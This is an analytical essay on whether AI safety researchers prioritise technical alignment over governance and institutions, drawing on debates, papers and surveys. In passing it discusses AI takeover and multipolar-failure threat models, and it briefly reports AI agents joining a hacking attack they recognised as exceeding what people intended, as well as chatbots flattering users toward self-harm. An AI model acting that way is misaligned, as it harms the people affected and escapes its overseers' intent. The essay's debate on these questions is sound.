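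This is a good answer to anyone who thinks inventing precautions is pointless because people may ignore them. Casper said he didn't think that and was glad that level-4 laboratories exist. Engineers have already built level-4 laboratories, just as they have already made reactors and bombs do what their users want, so neither this analogy nor Casper's own helps to decide whether AI has reached that stage. Having a level-4 laboratory could also lead officials to approve an experiment they would otherwise have refused, which is close to Casper's worry about alignment.

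### From what researchers say to how they act

Casper replied that he would not put words in anyone's mouth, but that large parts of the AI safety community *act* as though alignment were sufficient. He included most people who work on interpretability, on deception by AI systems, and on alignment methods that would keep working as systems become more capable.

Casper's reply shifts from what alignment researchers believe to how they act. The conduct he mentions, working on interpretability, is poor evidence that they believe alignment is sufficient, because people who think it merely necessary would do the same work. To show that researchers act as though alignment were sufficient, he would need behaviour that distinguishes the two groups, such as campaigning against liability laws for AI companies or declining to move money into governance when the available technical projects were weak.

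Byrnes objected that the argument was circular. If the "AI safety community" means people who work on technical alignment, then of course its members turn out to work on technical alignment. He offered some actions of his own:

- MIRI had left technical alignment for governance.
- The funder Open Philanthropy was probably paying for as much governance and outreach as technical alignment.
- The careers organisation 80,000 Hours was steering people into both.
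- Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center had given rise to METR, which evaluates AI models.

He admitted that he didn't know the ratios for the second and third.

The objection succeeds against what Casper had just written. The charge can avoid circularity if the community includes everyone trying to reduce the risk, whatever their job, but then it needs headcounts and budgets as evidence. Casper avoided circularity differently, by saying in his last reply to Byrnes that he was addressing a specific audience, such as "the frontier companies and allies", whose focus on alignment was out of proportion to its usefulness. This version isn't true by definition, since a company could divide its efforts differently. It is also much narrower than the essay's charge, which covers the whole community. Byrnes's list doesn't count against this version, because the list includes no frontier companies.

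Slate Star Codex's *Fallacies Of Reversed Moderation* (2018) describes a pattern that may explain why the two men disagreed so much at first. In its example, some people in Silicon Valley say that political solutions to climate change are central but that high-tech ones are worth a look too. Others, who want to rely on politics alone, hear them as caring only about technology. Similarly, a researcher who gives technical work more weight than a critic does can sound to that critic as if he thinks technical work is enough. Byrnes may also have misread Casper in this way. He complained that the essay's tone suggested working on institutions *instead of* alignment, and Casper replied, "I'm not saying that alignment solutions shouldn't exist."

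### Comparative advantage

Another commenter replied that they broadly agreed with Casper's view of the problem, but worked on technical safety because it was their comparative advantage and gave almost all their donations to AI governance. They had the impression, without much confidence, that most technical safety researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco were in a similar position.

Comparative advantage means that people should do the work they are best at relative to others, even if other work matters more. It is a complete defence of the commenter, who is in the same position as a car engineer with no talent for writing laws.

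Comparative advantage is a much weaker defence of a field than of an individual researcher. If a field recruits mainly people who are good at machine learning, nearly all of them will have a comparative advantage in machine learning. Each can be right to stay in technical work while the field has far too few lawyers. This comes close to Casper's first explanation of the imbalance, seen from the researcher's side. A division of labour excuses the people on one side of it only if there are enough people on the other, so Byrnes's four groups in biosafety would do little to support the defence if three of them were nearly empty.

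Donations can help to fill the other groups. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* (2024) disputes that small gifts merely replace money a large funder would have given anyway. Its author, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team writing in a personal capacity, had argued about this with several senior colleagues. If the author is right, the commenter's money adds to work on governance.

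However, "almost all of my donations" could be a large sum or a small one, and the amount matters. If technical researchers gave a tenth of their pay to governance, and a governance researcher cost as much to employ as a technical one, ten technical researchers would fund one governance researcher. That might be the right ratio, but the donors' sincerity wouldn't make it right.

### Casper's position in 2026

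In June 2026 Casper took a harder line in an interview with Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. He said he was pretty sure he would press a button to halt research on automated alignment, scalable oversight and superalignment if he had one. Fifteen months earlier, Byrnes had inferred a similar view from the tone of the essay, and Casper had denied holding it.

He gave two main reasons. The first is safety-washing. Alignment research lets a company talk about safety while building whatever it wants, without facing questions about what it releases. The second is the Jevons paradox. A more efficient steam engine burns less coal per mile, but people may then use engines so much more that total coal consumption rises. Casper thinks safer AI could work the same way. If a company plans to deploy 100 powerful systems, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident, the expected number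 of accidents is two. If better alignment halves the risk and the company responds by deploying 300, the expected number rises to three.

The arithmetic only works if deployment more than doubles when the risk halves. Casper does not estimate how strongly companies respond and says only that such a situation seems completely plausible. His own examples count against it to some extent. He points out that the failures behind three scandals of 2025 and early 2026 were foreseeable and easy to fix: ChatGPT flattering users to the point of sometimes encouraging suicide, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praising Hitler, and Grok undressing people in photographs. He says researchers had understood the machine-learning problems behind the first two by the end of 2023. But if companies release systems without precautions that have been known for years, a shortage of precautions does not hold them back, and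 halting alignment research might not slow them down much. The paradox is more convincing for a cautious company that would delay a release it thought unsafe.

Casper also told Shapira that you cannot "make AI safe by making safe AI", citing the history of image generators. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with filtered training data, filters on what users could request, and bans for people who broke the rules. Casper has looked for signs that any online community ever used it regularly to make fake sexual images of real people, and has found none. Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022. Anyone could download it, and its training data included a lot of pornography. Better models and step-by-step guides followed, and such images are now easy to make. OpenAI's precautions worked on its own model but did very little to protect people from having these images made of them.

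Casper still supports some technical work. He exempts from his criticism research that only removes dangerous abilities from a model, which is his own speciality. MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)*, a page from a training programme where he is a mentor, lists both technical safeguards and governance in his research stream, and he told Shapira that he spends only about half of his time on governance. He wants to stop work that makes very capable systems more obedient to their creators, and he wants more technical work that assumes somebody will try to misuse a model. His 2026 complaint is therefore partly about *which* technical work people do, a distinction that is lost when critics frame the priority claim, as they usually do, as a choice between technical and institutional levers.

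### Whether the two kinds of work compete

Byrnes thinks technical and institutional work are obviously not zero-sum, and that someone who believes in both should cheer for both. This depends on whose resources are at stake. A foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them, and so does a careers adviser talking to a single graduate. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, which Byrnes cites as evidence that the field cares about governance, are organisations that face this choice.

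Technical safety work and government oversight compete much less inside an AI company. If a company closed its alignment team, it would be more likely to move the staff to products than to pay for inspectors at a government agency. Casper is addressing companies, and it would probably take a tax to move their money into his priorities. He favours such a tax, along with more legal liability, partly because both would slow the companies down.

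Some technical researchers could move into policy more easily than others. Casper has a doctorate in computer science and a post in public policy, and says he might leave technical research altogether if safeguards for freely downloadable models became about ten times as robust. Byrnes studies the neuroscience of human social instincts and what it implies for designing AI motivations, and there is no obvious place in government for that work.

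The two kinds of work can also make each other more valuable. In the formula above, better safety practices raise the benefit of getting companies to follow them, and better enforcement raises the benefit of inventing practices. A government can hardly enforce a limit on a dangerous ability that nobody knows how to measure. Safety-washing would have the opposite effect if it reduced support for harder reforms, as Morozov feared easy fixes do. Casper identifies a motive for safety-washing but doesn't show that it has swayed any legislators.

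### Whether Casper's case needs alignment to be nearly solved

In their 2025 exchange, Casper told Byrnes that he did not think better alignment was necessary, because "it's more likely than not that we're already sufficiently good at it". He pointed to his essay, where he asks how likely it is that, if AI causes a catastrophe, the people who triggered it were following best safety practices. He thinks the chances are very small.

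Byrnes agreed that the chances were low, and said he also expects superintelligence to cause human extinction. These views are compatible because the answer to Casper's question depends on both how many developers are careful and how well their methods work. Suppose that five of 100 developers of very powerful AI follow best practice, which fails half the time, and that the other 95 are careless and fail nine times in ten. The careful developers would then cause 2.5 of an expected 88 disasters, or about 3 per cent. Their small share of disasters would therefore not be evidence that alignment is nearly solved.

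The scandals Casper cites are better evidence, because they show that known methods would have worked if the companies had used them. *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds that an automated auditor found models became substantially more aligned during 2025, except those from xAI, the maker of Grok. The article quotes Jan Leike, once chosen to lead OpenAI's superalignment team, as writing that alignment "is not solved" but increasingly looks solvable. Against this, Großmann cites METR's investigation of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI agents took part in the attack even though they had recognised that it went beyond what people intended.

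Byrnes would not be much reassured by the good news anyway. He expects the dangerous systems to work differently from today's chatbots, and he expects the usual cycle of noticing bad behaviour, switching the system off and trying again to fail catastrophically once systems are capable enough. Shapira thought the main disagreement with Casper was also about whether there will be second chances. Casper agreed that he thinks the world is more forgiving than Shapira does, but insisted that where catastrophes will come from is a separate question.

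Casper's view of current methods is also more qualified than the remark to Byrnes suggests. In the abstract of a talk, *Making Robust AI Safeguards Run Deep*, Casper (2026) says that models kept on company servers remain vulnerable to malicious instructions slipped into their input, and that models anyone can download remain vulnerable to retraining for harmful purposes. A model can fail to resist these attacks and still do what its designers want when nobody is attacking it, so he can consistently think that alignment is good enough and safeguards are not.

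Großmann makes the case for institutions without relying on optimism about alignment. He holds that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, and that even very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. Yet his conclusion is close to Casper's. He asks for resources now to make institutions and societies more resilient, because waiting for a solution that may never come would delay measures that are already needed. People can therefore conclude that the next hour is better spent on something other than alignment research whether they think alignment is nearly solved or unsolvable. That hour of research is most valuable if the problem is unsolved but solvable. Byrnes is betting that it is, though he isn't certain, and his plan for 2026 allows for proving that no solution exists.

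Casper also demands a halt to alignment research. If current methods are not good enough, halting the search for better ones would leave every developer, however careful, with methods that fail, and the only safe course would be not to build the systems at all. Casper told Shapira that if he were dictator he would gladly make AI development ten times slower. A slowdown would delay the need for a working method without providing one.

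## The charge that institutions are left until after technical success

Anyone who asks for a slowdown has to say what would end it. If it would end when researchers solve alignment, critics can make the sequencing claim, which is that the field puts institutions second. At least three views do put institutions second. Some people want law to give engineers more time. Others think companies will voluntarily adopt safe methods once these are cheap enough. Still others expect aligned AI to repair institutions where people have failed to.

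### Law that buys time for engineers

MIRI, which used to specialise in technical alignment research, calls on its website for a complete halt to work on AI "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". This is a political demand for a halt that would end once a technical problem was solved. Großmann quotes it as a sign that even prominent opponents of AI development think researchers can solve alignment once and for all, after which development can safely resume.

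The halt itself would take a great deal of political work. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* describes an "off-switch", the ability to shut down dangerous AI development in time. Governments would have to identify the relevant actors, track the hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree on who can order a stop. They might have to keep this up for a long time. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told the US Senate that the institute still hoped alignment was solvable in principle, but that it might take several generations of research. If it took three generations of 25 years, inspectors would be needed in data centres for 75 years, longer than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force. A body that has to last that long is hardly a stopgap, because it needs stable funding, a way to settle disputes and public consent.

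The plan's weak point is how it ends. Someone would have to certify that researchers had solved alignment, under pressure from governments and companies that had waited decades for approval. The demand for a halt doesn't specify who would certify this or who should control the system that follows. MIRI's home page says more loosely that a global moratorium should last "for as long as necessary", which allows for other conditions but doesn't name any.

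MIRI has a good reason for caring less about these questions. It thinks that superintelligence based on anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone, whichever nation or group built it. In its summary of the problem, MIRI reports that its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response. A parliament would lose control of such a system just as a dictator would, so it would hardly matter which of them owned it, and no court would survive to restrain it. This is the best case for putting alignment first, and it doesn't depend on optimism about technology.

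The argument shows that institutions can do nothing once a misaligned superintelligence has taken over, but not that they can wait until alignment has succeeded. That would follow only if institutions will be as easy to build later as they are now and nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. Traffic law can't make a car without brakes safe, but if a country put off traffic law until it had good brakes, its towns would already have grown up around cars.

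### Safety that is cheap enough to sell itself

The "alignment tax" is the extra money, time or performance that a developer gives up to align a system. A company that would lose a tenth of its product's usefulness by aligning it has a reason not to do so. Removing the tax would remove that reason, so if it is the main obstacle, researchers should reduce the tax towards zero, and adoption will follow. Some methods even have a negative tax, because customers prefer a chatbot that does what they ask. Byrnes's wish for cheap level-4 laboratories draws on the same idea, although he doesn't rely on it alone.

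Krueger hates the term "alignment tax". In *Sociotechnical AI safety* he objects that it assumes a company can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. He says many of the real trade-offs concern assurance, which means knowing that the system is safe. One way to get assurance is to have people check what an AI does before anyone acts on it, but this is slow. An organisation may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI that feeds its results straight back into itself takes milliseconds.

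Suppose a company's staff take two weeks to decide on each round of improvements, while a rival lets its AI decide in an hour. Leaving aside the time that experiments take, the careful company gets through 26 rounds a year and its rival gets through 8,760. A better alignment method can't remove this delay, because the slow part is human deliberation. The same amount of caution also puts the careful company further behind as the AI gets faster.

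A low tax may still be too high for a company that bears little of the risk. Krueger imagines making a billion dollars from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, but the owner's own risk of dying is only one in a million. Krueger would like to think he would refuse, but he expects that we would probably all die very quickly if such systems existed. If 10,000 people each ran one, the combined risk would be about 1 per cent.

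Casper's chatbot scandals also suggest that cheapness isn't enough, since the companies had easy fixes and didn't use them.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has long written about extinction risk, objects more generally that no advance in technical safety is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. An obedient AI can help its user write the code for an unsafe one. Interpretability tools help developers understand their models, and so build stronger ones sooner. A truthful AI will give true answers to someone building something dangerous. Critch thinks advances in alignment almost always speed up AI development, since a company can sell a system sooner if it does what customers want. He asks researchers to work out how people will use their results, not to stop their research. They can't work this out if they leave institutions until later.

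Critch also expects companies to make their systems only as reliable as they need to be to protect their own competitive position. If he is right, a lower alignment tax will make systems safer in ways that customers notice but will do little to protect everyone else.

### Leaving the repair to aligned AI

One commenter under Casper's essay rejected his view that AI safety is a never-ending struggle. Once people can control or align powerful AI, the commenter wrote, the prospects for global coordination and building institutions change completely, because most coordination problems are "things you can solve by being smarter". The commenter expected a decisive period of a few decades at most, in which humanity hands control to a successor, such as AI systems or people with enhanced intelligence. Much of that handover would be technical, in the commenter's view, because whether the successor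 will share our preferences is partly a technical question.

Casper suspected that this view depended on normal institutions losing control to a small regime, and he warned that people could easily use it to justify harmful acts. The commenter denied that the view depended on this, and said that governments had changed with the internet and the spread of democracy and would change again. The commenter cared about whether institutions made good decisions, and saw no value in the survival of the present ones for its own sake. They also said they didn't expect things to go this way, so the claim is about what aligned AI would make possible.

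The commenter's view has some historical support. The arms treaties of the 1970s were possible because the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos with spy satellites. Very capable AI might find many more ways to verify agreements.

Krueger suggests the opposite with a thought experiment in which everybody wakes up tomorrow a thousand times smarter. He has no idea what would happen, but he can't imagine that our current governance and norms would be sufficient. Many people would probably start to exploit flaws that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. Krueger and the commenter may both be right, because intelligence helps with some coordination problems and makes others worse.

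### Five obedient AIs in one market

Suppose five firms make the same fertiliser beside one lake. Each has an AI that does what the firm's owners want, so the technical problem is solved in the sense of task reliability. The owners want profit and need clean water from the lake. A cheaper process would save a firm $10 million a year but do $20 million of damage to the water, or $4 million for each of the five firms.

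Each AI calculates that, whatever the other four firms do, the cheap process saves its owners $10 million and costs them $4 million, a net gain of $6 million. Each AI obeys its owners and correctly advises them to adopt the process, and all five firms do. Each firm then saves $10 million but bears $20 million of damage, which leaves it $10 million worse off than if none had switched.

The commenter is right about this case. The AIs could negotiate a contract requiring any firm that used the cheap process to pay the others $7 million. That is more than the $6 million the firm would gain, so all five would keep to the clean process. Together they would be $50 million a year better off, and cleverer AIs would be better at writing the contract and catching cheats.

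However, the same AIs could agree in the same meeting to raise the price of fertiliser. If farmers buy 50 million bags a year, an extra dollar a bag would bring in almost $50 million more. Neither the farmers nor a village downstream would have a representative at the meeting, and if the pollution harmed only the village, no firm would have a financial reason to bring it up.

| Harm | Does obedience prevent it? | Would a deal among the firms prevent it? |
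| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI works against its own firm | Yes | No need for one |
| Pollution costs the firms more than it saves them | No | Yes |
| Pollution harms only a village downstream | No | No, they would lose money by it |
| The firms fix prices | No | No, the deal is the harm |
| Workers lose their jobs and their power to strike | No | No, the owners save on wages |
| The firms lobby to close the regulator | No, it makes lobbying easier | No, they would share the cost |
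| The firms build successors that may not obey | No | Yes, if they can check on each other |

The last row concerns alignment itself. Suppose each AI truthfully tells its owners that it could build a much more profitable successor with a 90 per cent chance of being obedient. A firm that refuses may go out of business. If all five firms accept and the risks are independent, the chance that all five successors are obedient is only 59 per cent. Competition can therefore undo a technical success in one generation of systems unless something stops the firms from taking this risk with the next.

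In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells stories in which this kind of competition leads to human extinction through AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. In one type of story, fully automated companies trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. He calls the competitive pressure behind this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because replacing one company changes little, since another will do the same thing.

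The obvious reply is that an aligned company would still serve its shareholders, who presumably want to stay alive. Critch answers that companies with no plan except to acquire more tend to outgrow those that spend on things people value. If one company reinvests all its profits and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another pays half its profits to its owners and grows by 5 per cent, the first will be about ten times as large after 50 years. But if the AI is obedient, the owners of the first company can tell it to stop whenever they like. Critch's extinction stories therefore require either owners who are too afraid of their rivals to give that order or AIs that no longer follow it, which would be misalignment after all. The harms to farmers, villagers and workers can occur without either condition.

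Großmann argues more generally that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics, even though all of them used models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. De Marzo and colleagues found that pressure to conform can drive a whole population of agents towards the opposite of the opinion each would hold by default. Großmann concedes that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so they are only suggestive. The example of the fertiliser firms avoids this problem because it assumes perfect obedience.

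Großmann also quotes Anthropic as writing that coordination doesn't "naturally emerge from stronger intelligence" or from aligning individual systems. That doesn't rule out people designing it. Großmann argues that even if researchers tried to align whole groups of agents, the problem would come back when those groups encountered other groups, human institutions and changing incentives.

### Whose goals the AI serves, and who decides meanwhile

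The hope that aligned AI will repair institutions depends on whose goals it pursues. If it follows its developer, it will repair what the developer thinks is broken. In Krueger's updated thought experiment, only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wakes up a million times smarter. If the AI follows its users, a tenant and a landlord will both have excellent AI lawyers, but the landlord will be able to afford more of them. Neither arrangement gives anyone a reason to build institutions that protect people who own no AI.

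If developers tried to make an AI that served the whole public, someone would have to say what the public wants. Engineers could learn how to point an AI at any goal and leave politicians to choose the goal later. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, calls the assumption behind this division of work "content indifference". He thinks it may be false, because a training method may make some goals easy to specify and others nearly impossible. In that case, engineers who choose a method also narrow the range of goals that politicians can choose from later.

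Grietzer also describes the "Berkeley Model of Alignment", which makes it seem natural to leave institutions until later. The model divides advanced AIs into those that have learned human values and those that want to take over or eliminate humanity. Teaching an AI human values is therefore practically necessary to prevent a takeover and practically sufficient for a good future, which leaves little for institutions to do. Grietzer says the model has lost influence among technical researchers but still informs much strategic discussion. He objects that an AI can understand human values without caring about them, and that companies and governments will use AI as one component among many. He wants technical safety and institutional reform to proceed together, and warns that controllable AI may amplify existing injustices if institutions are bad.

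Asking an aligned AI to reform a government raises a further difficulty. Most people would probably want such an AI to stay out of politics. It could then warn its users that voters were losing their influence and that only a major reform would help, but it would refuse to push the reform through. An AI that did push it through would be exercising political power, and some institution would have to authorise that beforehand.

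Today's institutions would also be in charge during the commenter's few decades. Legislators, courts and company boards would decide who could use the most capable systems, when an AI could act without human approval and how far the handover should go. If they chose badly, the AI that was supposed to repair these institutions would already belong to the wrong people. The view also holds only if there is enough time between the first AI that can help reform institutions and the first that could end them. A few decades might be enough, but two years would be too short for most treaties, even with excellent advice.

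### Influence that people may not get back

Waiting is riskier if people lose the means to reform institutions while they wait. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden takeover. The paper starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people to keep them running. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. As AI takes over this work, people may keep their votes and legal rights while organisations lose much of their reason to respond to them. Losses in one area can feed losses in another, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their money to influence elections.

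In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, another co-author, argues that civilisational forces could still cause humanity to lose control even if every AI faithfully followed the people operating it. The operators of a tax office or a factory would each get what they asked for, but citizens could lose their bargaining power without anyone having asked for that or having had the job of preventing it.

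*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI and argues that governments must pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It compares governments in that position to rentier states, which live off oil and depend little on their citizens' work. The comparison is rough, since the paper groups Venezuela with Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are much better off. Norway's case fits the paper's advice to act early, because the country already had stable democratic institutions when it found North Sea oil in 1969 and has kept them.

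People may start to lose influence well before AI can replace them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient, they could win despite reflecting the values of the people in them less faithfully in their work. More of the economy and culture would then drift away from human values, even though every team still included a person.

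*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios and observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because AI depends on chip factories and electricity grids, which a society with failing institutions may not be able to keep running. Progress might then stall before people had permanently lost their influence, though the failure of those institutions would itself be a disaster.

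Someone who wants to put alignment first could also reply that people with honest and capable AI advisers would see the danger coming and vote for a remedy. That is plausible while votes still bind governments but less plausible later, so even this reply gives a reason to strengthen elections and courts early.

### Evidence that would settle the order

Experiments could test whether intelligence solves coordination problems by itself. Researchers would put agents that had each passed strict alignment tests in competing firms, like the five by the lake, and measure what happened to outsiders. They would then repeat the experiment with more capable models. If outsiders did better as the models improved, with no new rules, the commenter's optimism would look justified. Großmann mentions a related proposal by Truong and colleagues to test whether rules, monitoring and sanctions stop AI agents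 from overusing shared computing power. If outsiders were safe only under rules of that kind, people would need to write the rules before deploying the agents.

An auditor could use records that companies already have to test the hope that low-cost safety methods will spread on their own. The auditor would note when the cost of a known method fell close to zero and how long each company then took to adopt it. A fair test would compare methods that please customers with methods that protect only other people. If companies adopted both kinds quickly, there would be less need for law.

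Evidence on whether voters lose political influence over time will take longer to gather. Some regions will automate faster than others, and researchers could check whether governments in the faster regions become less responsive to voters as tax revenue from wages falls. They could also track whether taxes on AI become harder to pass as AI companies provide more of a government's income. If so, each year of delay would make those taxes harder to pass.

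The case for alignment first depends most on how well present methods will work on much more capable systems. If they keep working, the danger that would make every institution irrelevant is smaller, and preventing it takes less of the available effort. If they stop working, MIRI's argument for a halt becomes stronger, and governments would need to be able to monitor data centres and enforce a treaty before researchers have found a solution.

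## What safety researchers say they believe

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security told its organisers where they thought more effort should go. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit, a small gathering for leaders of work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The median respondent put the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 at 25 per cent.

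The organisers asked whether the community working on such risks should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to each of several dangers. The scale ran from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Respondents agreed most clearly on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state. Its mean score was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more effort on it. Takeover by misaligned AI, the field's original worry, had a mean score of −0.14.

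The first of these results is strong evidence against the sufficiency claim. If a general uses obedient AI to seize a country, alignment hasn't failed, so someone who thought that solving alignment would make AI safe would have little reason to want more work on stopping him. The memos that attendees wrote for the summit also support this. The organisers report broad agreement that the risks from *aligned* AI, such as concentrated power, could be as important as alignment and deserve much more attention.

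The −0.14 is much less informative. If the answers had a typical spread of about one point, the standard error would be 0.13, so the result would be hard to distinguish from zero. The figure also averages two groups with different views on urgency. People who expected AI to be able to automate over 90 per cent of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected this later leaned clearly towards less.

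The organisers also asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and 58 attendees chose up to three each from a list of 14. The top four were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States, all of which concern institutions. Technical safety research came tenth, with 15 per cent, or about nine people. If everyone had used all three choices and spread them evenly, each sub-field would have received about 12 votes, so technical research was somewhat below an even share.

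This question is a better guide to what attendees think of technical work than the question about dangers. Someone who wants more effort on human takeover may have technical measures in mind, such as testing whether a developer has secretly trained a model to obey one person.

### Objections to the summit survey

One commenter on the published results thought the organisers had selected heavily for attendees who shared a cluster of views centred on effective altruism, which the commenter estimated represents maybe 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety. The organisers had also given attendees a reading list, which included several widely read memos by high-status members of the community that argued for prioritising human takeover. The commenter called this an echo chamber, in which organisers invite people who mostly agree, have them read what the most central among them think, poll them,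 and announce that the leaders of the field agree.

An organiser replied that the effect was real but smaller than the commenter suggested. The organisers had recommended some memos at the start, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the recommended ones did poorly. The organiser didn't have the full data, but thought many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. The organiser concluded from the survey that leaders in the field hold a wide range of views.

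Another commenter named five groups outside the main cluster: MIRI, the campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AIs and societies, and Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

More people from MIRI might have turned the −0.14 positive. But they would have been very unlikely to support the denial claim, since MIRI wants governments to halt AI development, and so would the campaigners for a pause. Academic machine-learning researchers are the group most likely to have changed the results. The attendees were also leaders, whereas the denial and sufficiency claims are about alignment researchers of every rank.

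The commenter who complained of an echo chamber also found the wording confusing. Some attendees may have assumed the community's resources would grow and voted for more of everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, so they had to mark something down. Suppose two people have identical views and care more about human takeover than about misaligned AI. One assumes a growing budget and answers +2 and +1, while the other assumes a fixed one and answers +1 and 0, with cuts elsewhere. Both still rank the two dangers in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the negative sign on the -0.14 score.

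### The next dollar and the whole budget

A marginal priority is where the next dollar or hour would do the most good. A total priority is whatever should get the largest share overall. Suppose a country spends $90 million a year on safer cars and $10 million on enforcing speed limits. An engineer who thinks the right split is $85 million to $15 million can say, several years in a row, that the next million should go to enforcement without ever wanting enforcement to get most of the money.

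People who write surveys know that the value of additional spending on a cause is easy to confuse with the cause's overall importance. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked whether work on preventing vast suffering is more important "at the margin" than work on existential risk. A footnote explained that this meant where the next dollar is best spent, not which area matters more overall. A panel of 14 alignment researchers answered the polls before they opened to the public in July 2026, and Brazilek and colleagues promised a report comparing the two sets of answers. Many of the questions are about topics such as AI consciousness and animal suffering, so the comparison is unlikely to reveal much about attitudes to institutions.

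The summit's questions were also about where additional resources should go, so the answers are compatible with the priority claim, and to some extent the attendees conceded it. An attendee who would put new money into advocacy before technical research is saying that effort is not well divided now. Casper says the same of the AI safety community, though he would move much more of its effort.

An attendee could resist this conclusion in two ways. First, the question was about the community's own resources, and AI companies already pay for technical safety work. A foundation could reasonably fund what companies won't without thinking that the world does too much technical research. Second, the best division of resources can change. Lobbying that would have been a waste of time in 2016 might work in 2026, so preferring more of it now doesn't imply that the field was wrong ten years ago.

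The preference also doesn't show that technical researchers should change jobs. There was broad agreement in the memos that the field is held back more by a shortage of talent than by a shortage of money. If so, those who voted for more policy work were partly asking for people the field doesn't have, and having neural-network specialists draft legislation may not fill that gap.

### Interviews and a survey from 2023 and 2024

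Euan McLean of the research organisation FAR.AI interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 (*Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024). He asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented AI from causing an existential catastrophe, and to say what the community had done. They could give more than one answer. Eight gave technical solutions an important part, seven emphasised regulation, six emphasised spreading a concern for safety among AI developers, and three wanted to slow development down. Two said they were unenthusiastic about regulation, and three thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

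Technical work gets much more support here than at the summit, but that doesn't prove that opinion has shifted. McLean asked what would have saved the world, which is closer to asking about total priorities, while the summit's organisers asked about new resources. The same person could answer "technical solutions" to McLean and "advocacy" to the organisers. The categories also overlap, because five of the eight who spoke of technical solutions meant thorough safety tests for frontier models, which developers could use voluntarily and regulators could use to enforce the law.

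Several interviewees described dangers that a technical solution would not remove. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1 per cent and the chance of AI locking in extreme inequality at around 5 per cent. Krueger said humanity's poor record on global coordination was the fundamental problem. One interviewee came closer to the sufficiency claim and suggested that if the first five or so human-level systems were aligned well enough, they might stop a sixth, misaligned one from seizing power. This would protect people only from an AI takeover, and another interviewee, Daniel Filan, doubted it would work.

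Critics will find their best evidence in what the interviewees said about the past. Three of them thought the movement had historically underrated policy and public outreach. McLean writes that for a long time most people in AI safety considered governance a dead end. They thought their only option was to solve the technical problems themselves and hope that whoever built the first human-level AI would use the solutions.

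This supports the priority claim, at least about those years, if governance was more promising than people thought. It doesn't support the denial claim, because a person who gives up on politics may still believe that politics will decide everything and that nothing can be done about it.

The interviewees disagreed about why the field had given up. Jamie Bernardi thought it was because rationalists (the community around LessWrong) mistrusted governments and doubted that people could solve coordination problems. Holly Elmore, who favours educating the public so that it puts pressure on governments, suspected that people generally had an unconscious desire for the solution to be technical, because they wanted the best way to save the world to be the work they already found fun.

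McLean warns against treating his numbers as poll results. He chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available. Some topics never came up in some interviews, so if seven people emphasised regulation, the other ten may also have thought it important.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed a larger sample and asked narrower questions. Working for the company AE Studio, they posted a form on LessWrong and offered to give $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. About 125 alignment researchers filled it in, and 18 per cent of them said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. More than 60 per cent agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". More than 55 per cent thought alignment should be a more multidisciplinary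 field. The respondents generally didn't believe that current research was on track to solve alignment.

Slowing AI dramatically would probably require governments, or at least an agreement among companies, so a researcher who wants a slowdown can't consistently think that politics makes no difference to AI risk. That researcher may still think that solving alignment would be enough, and want the slowdown to give alignment more time. Berg and colleagues say that support for a pause "naturally pairs" with pessimism about solving alignment in time, which would fit the sequencing claim. They didn't ask what should happen to the pause, or who should control AI, once alignment was solved.

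When asked to predict the views of the rest of the field, respondents were badly wrong on several questions. They expected only lukewarm support for making alignment more multidisciplinary. They thought their colleagues would see alignment research as incompatible with making AI more capable, but most did not. They also overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, by a factor of about two and a half.

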